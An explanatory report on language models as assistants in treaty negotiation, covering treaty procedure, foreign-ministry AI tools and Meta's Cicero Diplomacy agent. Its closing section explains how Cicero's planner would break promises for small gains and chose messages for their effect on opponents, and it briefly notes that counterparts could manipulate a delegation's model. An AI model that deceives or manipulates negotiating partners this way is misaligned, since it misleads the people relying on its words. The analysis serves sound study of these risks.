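# Language models as assistants in treaty negotiation: risks and safeguards

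## How a treaty is negotiated and where a language model enters

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds its parties under international law. Governments use treaties to set tariffs, share rivers, extradite suspects, limit weapons and end wars. Most of the work of negotiating a treaty goes into documents such as instructions, position papers, drafts, translations and legal opinions. Diplomats have begun to use language models for some of this work. These are AI systems trained on text that write, summarise, translate and answer questions in ordinary language. As an assistant, a model advises or drafts, while a human negotiator decides what the delegation says and agrees to. Zia and Waks (2025), in *Rethinking Diplomatic Negotiations in the Age of AI*, call this "augmented diplomacy" and expect it rather than the replacement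 of diplomats by machines.

### From mandate to ratification

A negotiation starts with a mandate, the government's instructions on what its delegation may offer, accept or refuse. In New Zealand, Cabinet grants the mandate, according to the foreign ministry's *International Treaty Making Guide* (MFAT, 2026). Officials may have to go back to Cabinet if new policy questions come up, the talks drag on or the government changes. The US State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) bars officials from holding exploratory talks on a treaty until the Secretary of State or an authorised officer approves in writing. That approval does not cover the eventual text, and negotiators may not present anything beyond their instructions as the US position.

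Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, observes that representatives often have unclear instructions, contradictory ones or none, and that their personal attitudes then matter a great deal. Without a clear written mandate, a model cannot check whether an offer falls within it.

The delegations then exchange positions, usually as a draft. The US State Department's *Guidelines for Concluding International Agreements* (2025) tell American negotiators to hand over a tentative text when the proposal is theirs, and to send any counterproposal home and wait for instructions. Where the parties disagree on wording, the shared draft shows each version in square brackets. A fisheries treaty might read: "The coastal state [shall] [may] license an annual catch of [35,000] [65,000] tonnes." Each bracket marks words that at least one delegation has not accepted, and a large conference can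 produce a draft with hundreds of them.

Delegations usually settle bracketed text in packages, trading concessions across articles. A government will give way on tonnage, for example, if it gains on inspection rights. Delegations often agree that no article binds anyone until all of them do, so an article without brackets may still be reopened if its package fails.

When the delegates have a full text, they usually agree to it *ad referendum*, meaning subject to approval at home. Before signature, lawyers check the agreed text for consistency, clarity and legal effect. This stage is called legal review, or scrubbing among trade officials. The free trade agreement between India and the European Union shows how long these later stages can take. Hindustan Times' *EU Commission takes crucial step to finalise India-EU free trade deal* (2026) dates the end of the talks to January 2026 and the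 European Commission's proposals for signature to September. Public accounts conflict on when the legal review finished. In August, government sources described it as complete (Times of Oman, *India-EU FTA legal scrubbing completed, signing expected by year-end*, 2026), but in late October India's foreign ministry said the text was still under review (Times of Oman, *Main negotiating tracks concluded for India-EU FTA, text undergoing legal scrubbing*, 2026). The parties plan to sign in December, and the European Parliament must then give its assent. Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU FTA Expected to Be Signed in Dec* (2026) gives mid-2027 for entry into force.

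Authentication establishes the definitive text of a treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the negotiating states choose the procedure. If they choose none, Article 10 provides for authentication by signature, signature *ad referendum* or initialling. Many treaties have authentic texts in more than one language, meaning that the parties have agreed that each version is legally definitive. Before an American official signs a two-language agreement, a US State Department language officer must normally certify in writing that both versions have the same meaning in all substantive respects.

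Signing a treaty is seldom the last step. For most treaties among many states, as MFAT explains, a signature obliges the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state becomes bound when it ratifies the treaty by executing a formal instrument of consent and exchanging it with the other party or depositing it with the treaty's custodian. Before ratification, a New Zealand select committee has 15 sitting days to report on the treaty, and in the United States two-thirds of the senators present must approve it.

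### What each side would settle for

The bracketed figures in the fisheries draft are opening positions. Each government also has a reservation point, the worst terms it would accept rather than leave without an agreement. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, defines it as the point where a party's best alternative to a deal becomes better than starting or continuing the negotiation. The distance between the two sides' reservation points is the bargaining range.

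Suppose the coastal state opened at 35,000 tonnes but would license up to 60,000, and the fishing state asked for 65,000 but would settle for 40,000. Both would then prefer any figure in the 20,000-tonne range from 40,000 to 60,000 to no agreement. Bargaining determines where they land in that range, and so whether nearly all of the gain goes to the fishing state, as at 58,000, or to the coastal state, as at 42,000.

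If the fishing state had needed at least 70,000 tonnes, the range would have been negative, and the two sides could not have agreed on a figure unless one of them moved its reservation point. A package that includes other issues can help. If the fishing state also offered to build a port, the coastal state might be willing to license up to 75,000 tonnes, giving a range of 70,000 to 75,000.

The example also shows why parties hide these points. A fishing state that knew about the 60,000 could refuse anything below 59,000 at little risk. Each delegation also tries to work out the other's figure. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, in *reservation point*, advises negotiators to estimate the counterpart's best alternative, target and reservation point before deciding whether to make the first offer. Secrecy can also prevent agreement, since two delegations that both exaggerate their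 minimum can end up rejecting a deal that both would have accepted.

### Wording left vague on purpose

Parties sometimes leave disagreements in the signed text on purpose. Klabbers took his title from the jurist Philip Allott, who described treaties as disagreement reduced to writing and rejected the idea that they record a meeting of minds. Diplomats call it constructive ambiguity when they choose a phrase that each side can read in its own way.

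Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein, in *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*, reconstruct how Israel and Jordan settled their dispute over shared water, the last and most contentious issue in the talks on their 1994 peace treaty. Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its water rights. Israel wanted fixed quantities from named sources because it feared that a right based on need would grow as Jordan's needs grew, and that talk of rights on one river, the Yarmouk, would invite claims on another, the Jordan. Late in the negotiation, the two sides broke the deadlock with the phrase "rightful allocation", which gave Jordan a word that echoed "rights" while allowing Israel to treat the allocation as the amounts listed in the treaty.

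Jordan and Israel had a similar dispute over the Sea of Galilee. Jordan asked for 200 million cubic metres of water a year, half of it from the lake, and Israel denied that Jordan had any standing as a state bordering the lake. The treaty never names the lake, although some of the water comes from it. Instead, the treaty gives the source as the Jordan River just upstream of a particular set of gates, and the drafters deliberately left "Jordan River" ambiguous.

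*Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, a study of the same treaty, found that some of its ambiguities reduced domestic opposition by letting each government present the deal differently at home. But ambiguity can cause problems later. Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, returned to the water agreement to examine when vague wording becomes harmful as the parties carry out a treaty. For instance, if a treaty doesn't say who bears a shortage, the omission causes no problems until a dry year.

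A language model asked to make a clause clearer may well replace "rightful allocation" with something precise and undo the compromise behind it. The negotiators know whether a loose phrase is a mistake or a deliberate compromise, but the text alone seldom shows which it is.

### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again until the answer is complete. The developer sets the billions of numbers inside the model by training it, first on a vast body of text to improve its predictions, and then on examples, ratings and tasks with checkable results to make its answers useful.

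What the model retains about fisheries law is spread through its numerical parameters, and it has no documents to consult unless someone supplies them. It generates text by favouring continuations that fit, and an invented article number fits a legal sentence as well as a real one. The basic procedure does not check the sentence against the treaty, so the model can state false things fluently. Developers train models to express doubt and check sources, which makes such errors rarer, but the remaining errors read just like the correct sentences around them.

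A ministry's confidential files are not, or should not be, in the model's training text, so the ministry has to supply them when a question is asked, usually through document retrieval. Software splits the files into passages and computes for each one a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a diplomat types a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the model's input. The model composes its answer from these passages and can cite them so the diplomat can check them. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández sees this as a cure for an old weakness of foreign services, whose staff change posts every three or four years and take their knowledge with them. A newcomer could ask what the country's position was on the last draft and get an answer from the record.

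The answer depends on the search, which can miss the one report that matters or return a draft that has since been replaced. The model can also misstate a passage even when it has the text. If the searchable files include the mandate, the model may reveal it in an answer, and leaking the reservation point would weaken the delegation's bargaining position.

An agent is a language model set up to take several steps by itself, such as searching files or exchanging messages with another party, whereas a chatbot stops after each reply. The developer gives the agent a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use one, a surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat, imagines a delegate who comes out of one meeting to find a summary of a parallel session, the revised draft with the relevant changes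 marked, and a first version of the analysis that the capital has just requested. He estimates that three diplomats with well-configured agents could do work that used to take fifteen, but this is a guess based on some months of experiments, and he gives no measurements. The extra steps also add risk, because later steps build on any early error, possibly before anyone has checked it.

### The work a model could take on

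Every stage of a treaty has some task that suits a model, and somebody already does that task.

| Stage | What a model could do | Who does it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Search earlier agreements and positions; draft the options paper for ministers | Policy officers in the lead ministry |
| Exchange of positions | Summarise the other side's statements; estimate its reservation point | Country analysts and the negotiator's advisers |
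| Bracketed draft | Track changes between versions and who supports which wording; suggest compromises | The delegation's drafting officer |
| Package deals | Set out combinations of concessions and compare them with the mandate | The chief negotiator, with economists and other specialists |
| Provisional agreement | Draft the report home and flag terms that go beyond instructions | The delegation's reporting officer |
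| Legal review | Find inconsistent terms, broken cross-references and conflicts with other treaties | Treaty lawyers |
| Authentication | Compare the language versions clause by clause | Translators and language officers |
| Signature | Compare the signing copy with the agreed text | The ministry's treaty office |
| Ratification | Draft the analysis for parliament and list the laws that need to change | Ministry officials and government lawyers |

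Besides producing documents, the people in the right-hand column catch problems and take responsibility for their work. A reporting officer who notices that an offer exceeds the mandate can intervene to stop it, and a lawyer signs an opinion and is answerable for it. For this reason, Pérez-Hernández leaves accountability to humans, along with political judgment, including the sense of when ambiguity helps a negotiation. A weaker human check would also let more of a model's mistakes through. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it, can weaken that check.

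Using a language model in this work risks manipulation, leaked positions, escalatory advice and defective text. A counterpart can manipulate a delegation's model into accepting poor terms, or the model can mislead the other side's negotiators. A position can leak through an answer, a log or an outside company's servers. Escalatory advice is advice to raise the level of threat or force in a dispute. It does the most harm in a crisis, when the delegation has little time to question it. Defective text may go unnoticed for years, until the parties dispute a clause and read it closely.

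## What foreign ministries and envoys use today

Governments' exposure to manipulation, leaks, escalatory advice and defective text depends on how directly they use language models in negotiations. Most systems that foreign ministries have publicly described help staff read and write documents before or between sessions. A few suggest what a delegate might say during talks, and a Russian presidential envoy has described how AI can draft an entire agreement. The table separates tools in use from pilots and plans.

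| System or plan | Who is behind it | Status | Closest it comes to a negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateChat | US State Department | In general use | Searches cables and drafts documents for staff |
| Negot[AI]tor | ADST, a US association that records diplomats' memories | In testing | Suggests strategies drawn from past negotiations |
| Agents and classified AI systems | US State Department | Announced in 2025 | None described |
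| Document tools of the data lab | German Federal Foreign Office | Some in use, some prototypes | Compare the positions of other countries |
| NegotiateAI and NegotiateCOP | German ministries and GIZ, the state development agency | Open to the public | Compare written submissions to UN talks |
| ClimateAction-AI | AGNES, an expert group that supports African negotiators | Open to the public | Suggests lines to say in the room |
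| Diplomacy at "machine speed" | David Lammy, as British foreign secretary | Statement of intent | None described |
| AI-drafted agreements | Kirill Dmitriev, Russian presidential envoy | Described in public remarks | Drafts the text and tilts it towards one side |

### The US State Department

The State Department's main tool is StateChat, an internal chatbot created to cope with the volume of the department's paperwork. In 2023 its staff wrote an average of 6,300 cables (diplomatic messages between embassies and Washington) a day, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*. The fund, which finances technology projects across the US government, began investing in the chatbot in May 2024. The U.S. Department of State's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) reports that about 150 people tried the first version. It gave each user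 a single conversation, deleted it after 24 hours and took hours to process an uploaded document. During five months of wider testing, the number of users rose to 8,000. By June 2026 StateChat had more than 62,000 users and had been adopted across 98% of American diplomatic posts, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

A chatbot can help a negotiator much more if it has access to the documents the negotiator reads. The US State Department spent about a year obtaining a "High" security authorisation for its chatbot, StateChat, and could then connect it to cables, shared files and internal reports. The authorisation covers information that the US government calls sensitive but unclassified. Many negotiating mandates are probably classified, especially on security matters, and staff could not put those into StateChat.

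The Technology Modernization Fund says users report saving an average of two hours a week with the tool, and it projects savings of nearly two million hours in 2026. If all 62,000 users saved two hours a week, the total would be more than six million hours a year, so the two figures are consistent only if far fewer people save that much. The two-hour figure is also based on users' own estimates, and someone still has to check the tool's drafts.

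One known use is in personnel management rather than negotiation. *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (Reuters, 2025) described a cable announcing that StateChat, which runs on Palantir and Microsoft technology, would help choose the officers who sit on promotion panels.

The department also had to switch the chatbot's underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after the president ordered an end to Anthropic contracts, according to the news aggregator Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. The new model's training data ended in May 2024, while Claude's ended in June 2025. After the switch, a diplomat who asked about a government that took office in early 2025 could get a worse answer unless the software retrieved a recent document. Such a change during long talks can alter the quality of the advice a delegation gets from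 one week to the next, without anyone on the delegation having chosen it.

The US State Department's Enterprise Data and AI Strategy, released on 30 September 2025, covers both existing tools and planned ones. According to MeriTalk, the existing tools include StateChat and a shared catalogue of more than 1,400 data sets. The department also planned agents for administrative work, crisis response and oversight of foreign aid, but none of these tasks involves bargaining with another government. Its other plans included AI systems for classified material and simulations for training diplomats.

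Diplomats use AI more directly for negotiation in training. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski 2026) describes an event in autumn 2025 at which ten teams of diplomats spent six hours building AI tools for training problems. They finished ten tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation and one for diplomatic history, using software the department already had and no professional developers. Kruchoski, a former senior official who now works for a consultancy, thinks the most important innovation is happening at this level. He also cites an officer who finished several days' work in an afternoon by using three AI systems to analyse reactions to a policy speech, condense cable traffic and draft recommendations. Workflows that individual officers put together leave little public trace, so official descriptions probably understate how much diplomats already use AI to prepare for meetings.

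Negot[AI]tor won first place at a 2025 hackathon of the National Foreign Affairs Training Center, probably the same event. According to ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*, the tool draws on the association's oral history interviews with diplomats about their careers and on *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published series of historical diplomatic documents. It connects episodes in these records to a user's current problem, suggests a strategy and helps the user anticipate the other side's response. ADST promotes it for education and training and says it is still being tested.

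Using these sources helps protect secrecy because the records are public and contain no current mandate, but it also limits the information available to the bot. Oral histories are often recorded long after the event, and people who remember a successful negotiation may give their own tactics too much credit. Both collections show foreign governments mostly as American officials saw them, so a prediction that a counterpart will give way under a deadline may repeat an American misreading from an earlier negotiation. ADST reports no test results for such predictions and does not name the underlying model.

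### The German Federal Foreign Office

In 2021 the German federal government decided to put developers inside its ministries by creating data labs, and it has since set up 16, including one in the Foreign Office. Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026) includes a transcript of a February 2026 panel in Delhi where Raphael Leuner, a data scientist at the Foreign Office, described the lab's work. Earlier government software projects could take two years, which Leuner considers too slow for AI. His lab works directly with diplomats in Berlin and abroad. It has adopted a general chat application from one of the German states and develops more specialised tools, including some that support negotiations.

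Leuner uses "negotiation support" to mean mainly help with reading. Diplomats spend much of their time reading large piles of documents to find out what other countries want and how companies, academics and campaign groups are trying to influence the talks. Leuner's colleague Norman Schulz told the same panel that people would continue to make the decisions. He also hoped that German diplomats would not leave their reports to AI, because every report would then be the same.

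Germany's Foreign Office led the country's negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology adopted in 2024. It received hundreds of submissions from governments, companies and campaign groups in two incompatible formats. The contractor Omdena built a tool that summarised the submissions and mapped how far apart the parties' positions were. The map used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between two parties across all topics. If one government scores 2 on data protection and 4 on human rights, and another scores 5 and 3, the distance between them is 3 + 1 = 4. A negotiator can use the map to find likely allies in minutes, but somebody still has to read the submissions, because the same distance could reflect a disagreement about a deadline or about sovereignty.

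Omdena also published quality scores on a scale from 0 to 1. On groundedness, which measures whether the source text supports an answer, the version of the tool built on extracted passages scored 0.99 and the version built on rewritten summaries scored 0.88. The summary version scored higher on correctness, at 0.96 against 0.90. These are the contractor's own numbers, from automated grading software. The lower groundedness score matters for diplomacy because an unsupported sentence in a summary can attribute a position to a government that never took it, and a delegation may then make an offer to meet a demand that the government never made.

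Other German projects are further from daily use. Telekom MMS's *Use Data Faster* describes a prototype that collects documents from the UN's digital library and summarises them on PLAIN, the data and AI platform that the Foreign Office's data lab developed. *PLAIN 2.0* (Mangelsdorf, 2026) presents the platform's new version as a shared cloud for any interested federal authority. In 2022 SWP, a Berlin research institute, studied with the Foreign Office whether AI could forecast how states would act on a cybercrime resolution in the UN General Assembly. SWP's researchers judged that the systems of that time were still prone to error.

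In its digital strategy of December 2025, *Bessere Außenpolitik durch digitale Unterstützung* ("better foreign policy through digital support"), the German Foreign Office sets the broader aim of using its data, including reports from about 230 missions abroad, to produce recommendations for action. A recommendation goes further than a summary because it proposes what Germany should do about the other side's position, as well as describing it. The strategy does not mention negotiations.

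Leuner's lab relies mostly on open-source technology, meaning software and models that anyone can download, run and adapt. The Auswärtiges Amt's AI charter, the *KI-Charta*, treats this as important for explaining how a system reached its result. Running a model on the ministry's own servers also keeps diplomats' questions away from an outside company. But Leuner said that many of the leading open models now come from China, and Schulz argued that a Chinese model would still bring Chinese ways of thinking into its answers when run on German servers.

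### Britain, Estonia, India and Croatia

Evidence from other ministries is thinner, and much of it concerns services to citizens. *Beyond Borders* (Blaser, 2026), an article in The Foreign Service Journal by a retired US diplomat, reports that the Estonian foreign ministry uses AI tools for translation and document authentication. Translation is relevant to treaty work, but the article does not describe Estonian diplomats using these tools on treaty texts. It also covers India's MADAD portal, which citizens abroad use to file complaints and requests for help, and which Indian missions use to track cases. The portal has no role in negotiations.

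Croatia's Bilateral Navigator is closer to a negotiator's needs. It combines economic, cultural, defence and other data into profiles of the relationship between any two of 193 countries, more than 18,500 pairs in all. Before opening trade talks, a small ministry could use it to see whether a counterpart depends heavily on one export market. A negotiator would still have to find out what each state would accept.

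On a visit to Singapore as British foreign secretary, David Lammy predicted that AI would transform diplomacy, which in his view "needs machine speed", as Hemrajani and Tan recount in a 2025 commentary for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. He also insisted that diplomacy would keep a human touch. Hemrajani and Tan see AI as useful for a small state such as Singapore, for example to model the consequences of different strategies in a dispute over resources or borders. Lammy's remarks set a direction for British policy, but they are not evidence that British negotiators already work this way.

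### The case for small delegations

A large state can send separate teams to working groups and informal meetings held at the same time, but a delegation of two has to choose which to attend. GIZ's *Negotiate more effectively with AI* reports that at the UN talks on a plastics treaty in Geneva in August 2025, some countries had two experts to read all the submissions, while others had dozens of staff. The UN stored the documents in an unstructured database. GIZ's free application, NegotiateAI, sorted them by theme, answered questions in several languages, compared country positions and tracked changes in the draft treaty.

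Three German ministries, including the Foreign Office, and GIZ built NegotiateCOP for the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025. *Small delegations, big impact*, from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), explains how it works. The platform takes thousands of submissions from the UN climate convention's website and uses language models to analyse them. Users can browse by topic, compare two countries' positions side by side or ask questions and get answers based on the submissions. The tool also tries to identify each country's "red lines".

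A red line in a public submission is a position the government wants others to see, and it may be stricter than the government's reservation point. In the fisheries example, a coastal state could write that it will never license more than 35,000 tonnes while its mandate allows 60,000. A delegation that treated the tool's answer as the real limit would stop pushing too early. The comparison is useful for finding allies and drafting questions, but much less useful for deciding how hard to push.

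AGNES's *ClimateAction-AI*, a tool for African negotiators, interprets agenda items and draft texts for African interests, finds points of leverage, and suggests negotiating moves and short lines for a delegate to say in the room. A delegate may read out a suggested line a minute later, so there is less time to check it than a briefing paper. The tool shows its sources where its library supports a point. In an earlier description of its AI tool, AGNES said that anyone could use it and that its answers linked to UN climate documents. Negotiators from nine African countries also used AI together in Bonn in July 2025 to set priorities and find common ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025).

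Foloppe (2025), in the master's thesis *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, tested the argument by interviewing six diplomats in Geneva and three outside experts. The diplomats represented Andorra, Barbados, the Central African Republic, Latvia, Malta and Nauru, all in missions with five or fewer diplomats. They described uses such as summarising reports, preparing speeches, recalling a country's earlier positions and finding possible co-sponsors. The diplomat from Nauru found AI fairly accurate at identifying supporters and arguments, and ended up co-signing a resolution. The Central African diplomat saw little use for such predictions because instructions from the capital determine the position.

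Time zones make the staffing problem worse. Officials in Barbados are unavailable during the Geneva morning, and officials in Nauru during the Geneva afternoon. A diplomat who cannot reach the capital may turn to a chatbot for quick background or an argument. The chatbot has no authority to change the diplomat's mandate, and the diplomat may have to judge alone whether a suggestion falls within it.

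One of the six diplomats sometimes gave ChatGPT sensitive information to save time on summaries and speeches, and considered the service safe enough. Other diplomats avoided this, but small missions rarely had rules or the money for a system of their own. The delegations that would benefit most from an assistant can therefore be the least able to protect the information they give it.

### Why large states may gain more

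Larger delegations can use the same tools and have more staff, money and confidential data to use with them. When Foloppe asked whether AI would reduce the imbalance between delegations, only the diplomats from Barbados and Nauru said it would. The other four expected small missions to become more efficient without closing the gap. The three experts were also doubtful, and the Harvard professor among them thought AI would widen the gap.

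A free tool that compares public submissions is most useful to a delegation that could not otherwise read them, since a large ministry already has people who do. Large states have the advantage when the information is private. StateChat can connect to the State Department's cables, which number thousands a day and include reports of private conversations with foreign officials. A public climate tool cannot draw on such material. Large states can also pay for secure hosting and have specialists who notice when a summary is wrong.

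An assistant also cannot attend a meeting in place of a missing delegate. It can summarise a meeting only if someone supplies a recording or minutes, and the Latvian diplomat in Foloppe's study used one this way only for high-level meetings with public minutes. Large states settle many points in informal consultations that leave no public document, so a small delegation could follow every official text and still miss what was agreed there.

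The interviews are too few to show which effect is larger. Foloppe contacted several dozen missions, and about one in five invitations led to an interview. The diplomats who agreed may have been more interested in AI than those who did not. Foloppe also relied on their accounts and did not measure negotiating results.

AIA NRW's *AI Use in International Climate Negotiations* reports a similar division among 17 people whom Yi hyun Kang interviewed at the UN climate talks in Bonn. They included delegates, campaigners, developers of AI tools and representatives of indigenous and youth groups. Some thought AI could help poorer countries overcome gaps in information, while others feared that unequal access would reinforce existing differences in power. Some rejected AI on principle. Several worried that participants would listen less carefully if a machine recorded and summarised everything, which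 would harm large and small delegations alike. Kang judged the changes so far to be subtle.

The AI Negotiation Forum, whose partners include Harvard University and the Geneva Graduate Institute, is conducting a wider survey of how negotiators use AI. Its *Call for Contributions* (2025) announced a first online meeting on the subject for January 2026. The forum later published a final report on that meeting and ran a new 30-question survey through October and November 2026. It says focus groups and a second meeting will follow on 9 and 10 January 2027. Because respondents volunteer through a public website, the survey can show how interested practitioners work, but not what share of all diplomats use AI.

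### Dmitriev on drafting agreements

On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev described a use much closer to the text of a treaty. Dmitriev heads the Russian Direct Investment Fund and is President Putin's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, not a foreign ministry official. He told reporters that AI certainly helps in preparing for negotiations, according to ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). He said a user can enter data, ask what an agreement would look like, for example a diplomatic one, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position better and with stronger arguments. He added that nobody should rely on AI alone and that people must always check its output.

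Dmitriev spoke about what one can do with AI and did not say that a Russian delegation had presented such a draft. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, in *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026), took him to mean a peace deal with Ukraine. That is plausible, since he has negotiated on the war for Putin, but he names no particular treaty in the quoted remarks. Researchers have built a simulator for a Ukraine–Russia agreement, but nothing in his remarks suggests that he used it.

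It is equally unclear which model he meant. He praised Russian models and said they could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough". But АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) pointed out that, shortly before, he had described talking about Russia with Grok, an American model. If an envoy asked a foreign company's service to improve a draft agreement, the request could reveal his government's priorities.

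Diplomats and lawyers have always drafted in their own side's favour. A model makes this quick to repeat, and Dmitriev's second question can only move the text further in that direction. In the fisheries example, a first draft might set the catch at 50,000 tonnes, which both governments would accept. The coastal state's envoy asks for a version that better reflects its position, and the model lowers the figure to 35,000. The new draft is better for the coastal state on paper, but the fishing state needs at least 40,000 and will refuse to sign. An envoy who wants an agreement would also have to ask whether the other side could accept the text, which neither of Dmitriev's questions covers.

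### What governments have not disclosed

Public accounts of these systems do not identify a treaty clause that AI drafted or a concession that a delegation made on its advice. The State Department's user count covers everyone from visa officers to ambassadors, so it does not show how many people use StateChat to prepare for negotiations. Leuner mentioned negotiation tools without naming the talks or the models. Much of the detail about performance comes from organisations that built or paid for the tools, and they are more likely to publish hours saved than errors.

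Ministries have some good reasons for this secrecy. A counterpart that knew which model a delegation used could run the same model, test different offers and learn which ones it tended to recommend accepting. Protecting users can also make a tool harder to evaluate. NegotiateCOP does not store questions or interactions, so a delegation can ask about a rival's position without leaving a record on the platform, but its developers have no log to check how often delegates received a wrong answer.

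## Cicero: a Diplomacy-playing system that negotiated with people

Governments publish little about how their assistants perform in talks, so much of the measured evidence on machines that negotiate comes from games. The best-known case is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy with people by exchanging written messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented it as the first AI system to reach human level in the game. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and newer general-purpose models now play the same game. Cicero is still useful to study because outside researchers have compared the promises in its messages with the moves that followed.

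### The rules

In Diplomacy, seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey, starting in 1901. The map of Europe has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 supply centres wins outright. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), a companion document by the same Meta team, sets out the orders a player can give. An army or fleet can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. A fleet can also carry an army across the sea. When two units contest a region, the one with more support usually takes it, and if their support is equal, both usually stay where they were. A player who attacks without support from other players therefore makes little progress.

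Before the spring and autumn moves, the players talk privately in pairs. They can propose joint attacks, agree truces, pass on rumours about a third player or lie. Then all seven submit secret orders, which take effect at the same time. The rules don't require anyone to keep a promise. Players call this full-press Diplomacy, to distinguish it from a version without messages.

Outright wins are rare. In the league that Cicero joined, play stopped at the end of the game year 1908, and each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of the number of centres held. Suppose five players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres and the other two have none. The squares add to 250, so the leader gets 100/250, or 40%, and the runner-up gets 64/250, or about 26%. Two extra centres make a difference of about 14 percentage points, so an ally's undefended centres become a strong temptation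 near the end.

### From a plan to a message

Cicero combined a planner that chose moves with a language model that wrote messages. The link between them was an "intent", the developers' term for a list of moves for Cicero's own units and for those of the player it was writing to.

The planner first predicted what everyone else would do. Meta trained a model to predict people's moves from the board and the conversation, using data from 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included messages. A model trained only to imitate people was easy to fool. In one position, such a model gave a probability of about 94% that England would send an army to Norway. When Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, the model gave Belgium a probability of 85%. In the training games, people usually thanked each other for an agreement only when they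 had made one.

To avoid this weakness, the planner assumed that players also look after their own interests. It treated each player $i$ as choosing a policy $\pi_i$, meaning a set of probabilities over possible moves, to maximise

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score given the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is the prediction based on human games and the conversation so far. The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far the forecast policy departs from that prediction. The larger $\lambda$ is, the closer the forecast stays to what people usually do after such a conversation, and the less the player's expected score affects it. The scores came from a value function, a network trained through games the system played against itself. Researchers later used the same function to flag probable lies when Cicero advised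 human players.

For its own move, Cicero picked the action $a$ with the highest value of $u_i(a) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a)$, where $\lambda = 0.003$. The second term slightly favours moves that fit the conversation. Suppose that, given Cicero's messages so far, a human player would be ten times as likely to keep a promise as to break it. The bonus for keeping it is 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. The points in a game add up to 1, so the planner would break the promise whenever doing so raised its expected score by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the weight is small and say it made Cicero prefer consistency when several moves had similar values.

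Cicero then wrote its messages to fit this plan, or intent, which covered both its own move and the recipient's. Its own was the move it currently meant to play. For the recipient, it chose the plausible move that was best for Cicero. If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the message might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

To teach the language model this connection, the developers labelled old human messages with the moves they implied. They did the labelling with a second model, which they trained only on turns that looked truthful, dropping the 5% most likely to be followed by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". On a test set of 194 messages, the labels matched the content 97% of the time. The developers did not filter out lies in this way for the model that wrote Cicero's messages, so it learned from human conversations that still contained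 them.

Several filters checked Cicero's draft messages. An ensemble of 16 classifiers looked for nonsense and rejected about 53% of the drafts in league play. Another filter removed messages that made the planned move look less likely. In a test, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan but also discarded 24% of the others. At sensitive moments, a third filter took eight drafts, estimated how the recipient would react to each and dropped the three that were worst for Cicero's expected score. The developers wanted to stop Cicero from telling a neighbour which of the neighbour's regions it was about to attack. The system therefore selected messages partly for their effect on the other player's behaviour, which falls short of plain honesty.

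Cicero recalculated its intents every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. A promise could therefore match the plan when Cicero sent it but not a minute later. The published method had no step for sending the other player a correction.

### The 2022 league

Meta entered Cicero in an anonymous online league, where it played 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 a game. It scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. In a seven-player game, equally good players would average 14.3% each. Cicero came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament within the league. It ranked tenth among all 83 players, though six of the nine people above it had played only one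 game.

The players did not know that they were facing a machine until Meta told them after the research. In Meta's earlier experiments without messages, some people had tried to identify the AI in order to attack it. No message during the league games suggested that a player suspected a bot, although one player wondered about it in a post-game chat. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero went unnoticed partly because turns were short and people make odd mistakes too. They also acknowledge that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and had no model of how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

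### Deception in the game logs

Dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, and Meta's team took some pride in winning with little of it. Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote on Twitter that the team had designed Cicero never to backstab intentionally and that all its messages matched what it planned to do at the time.

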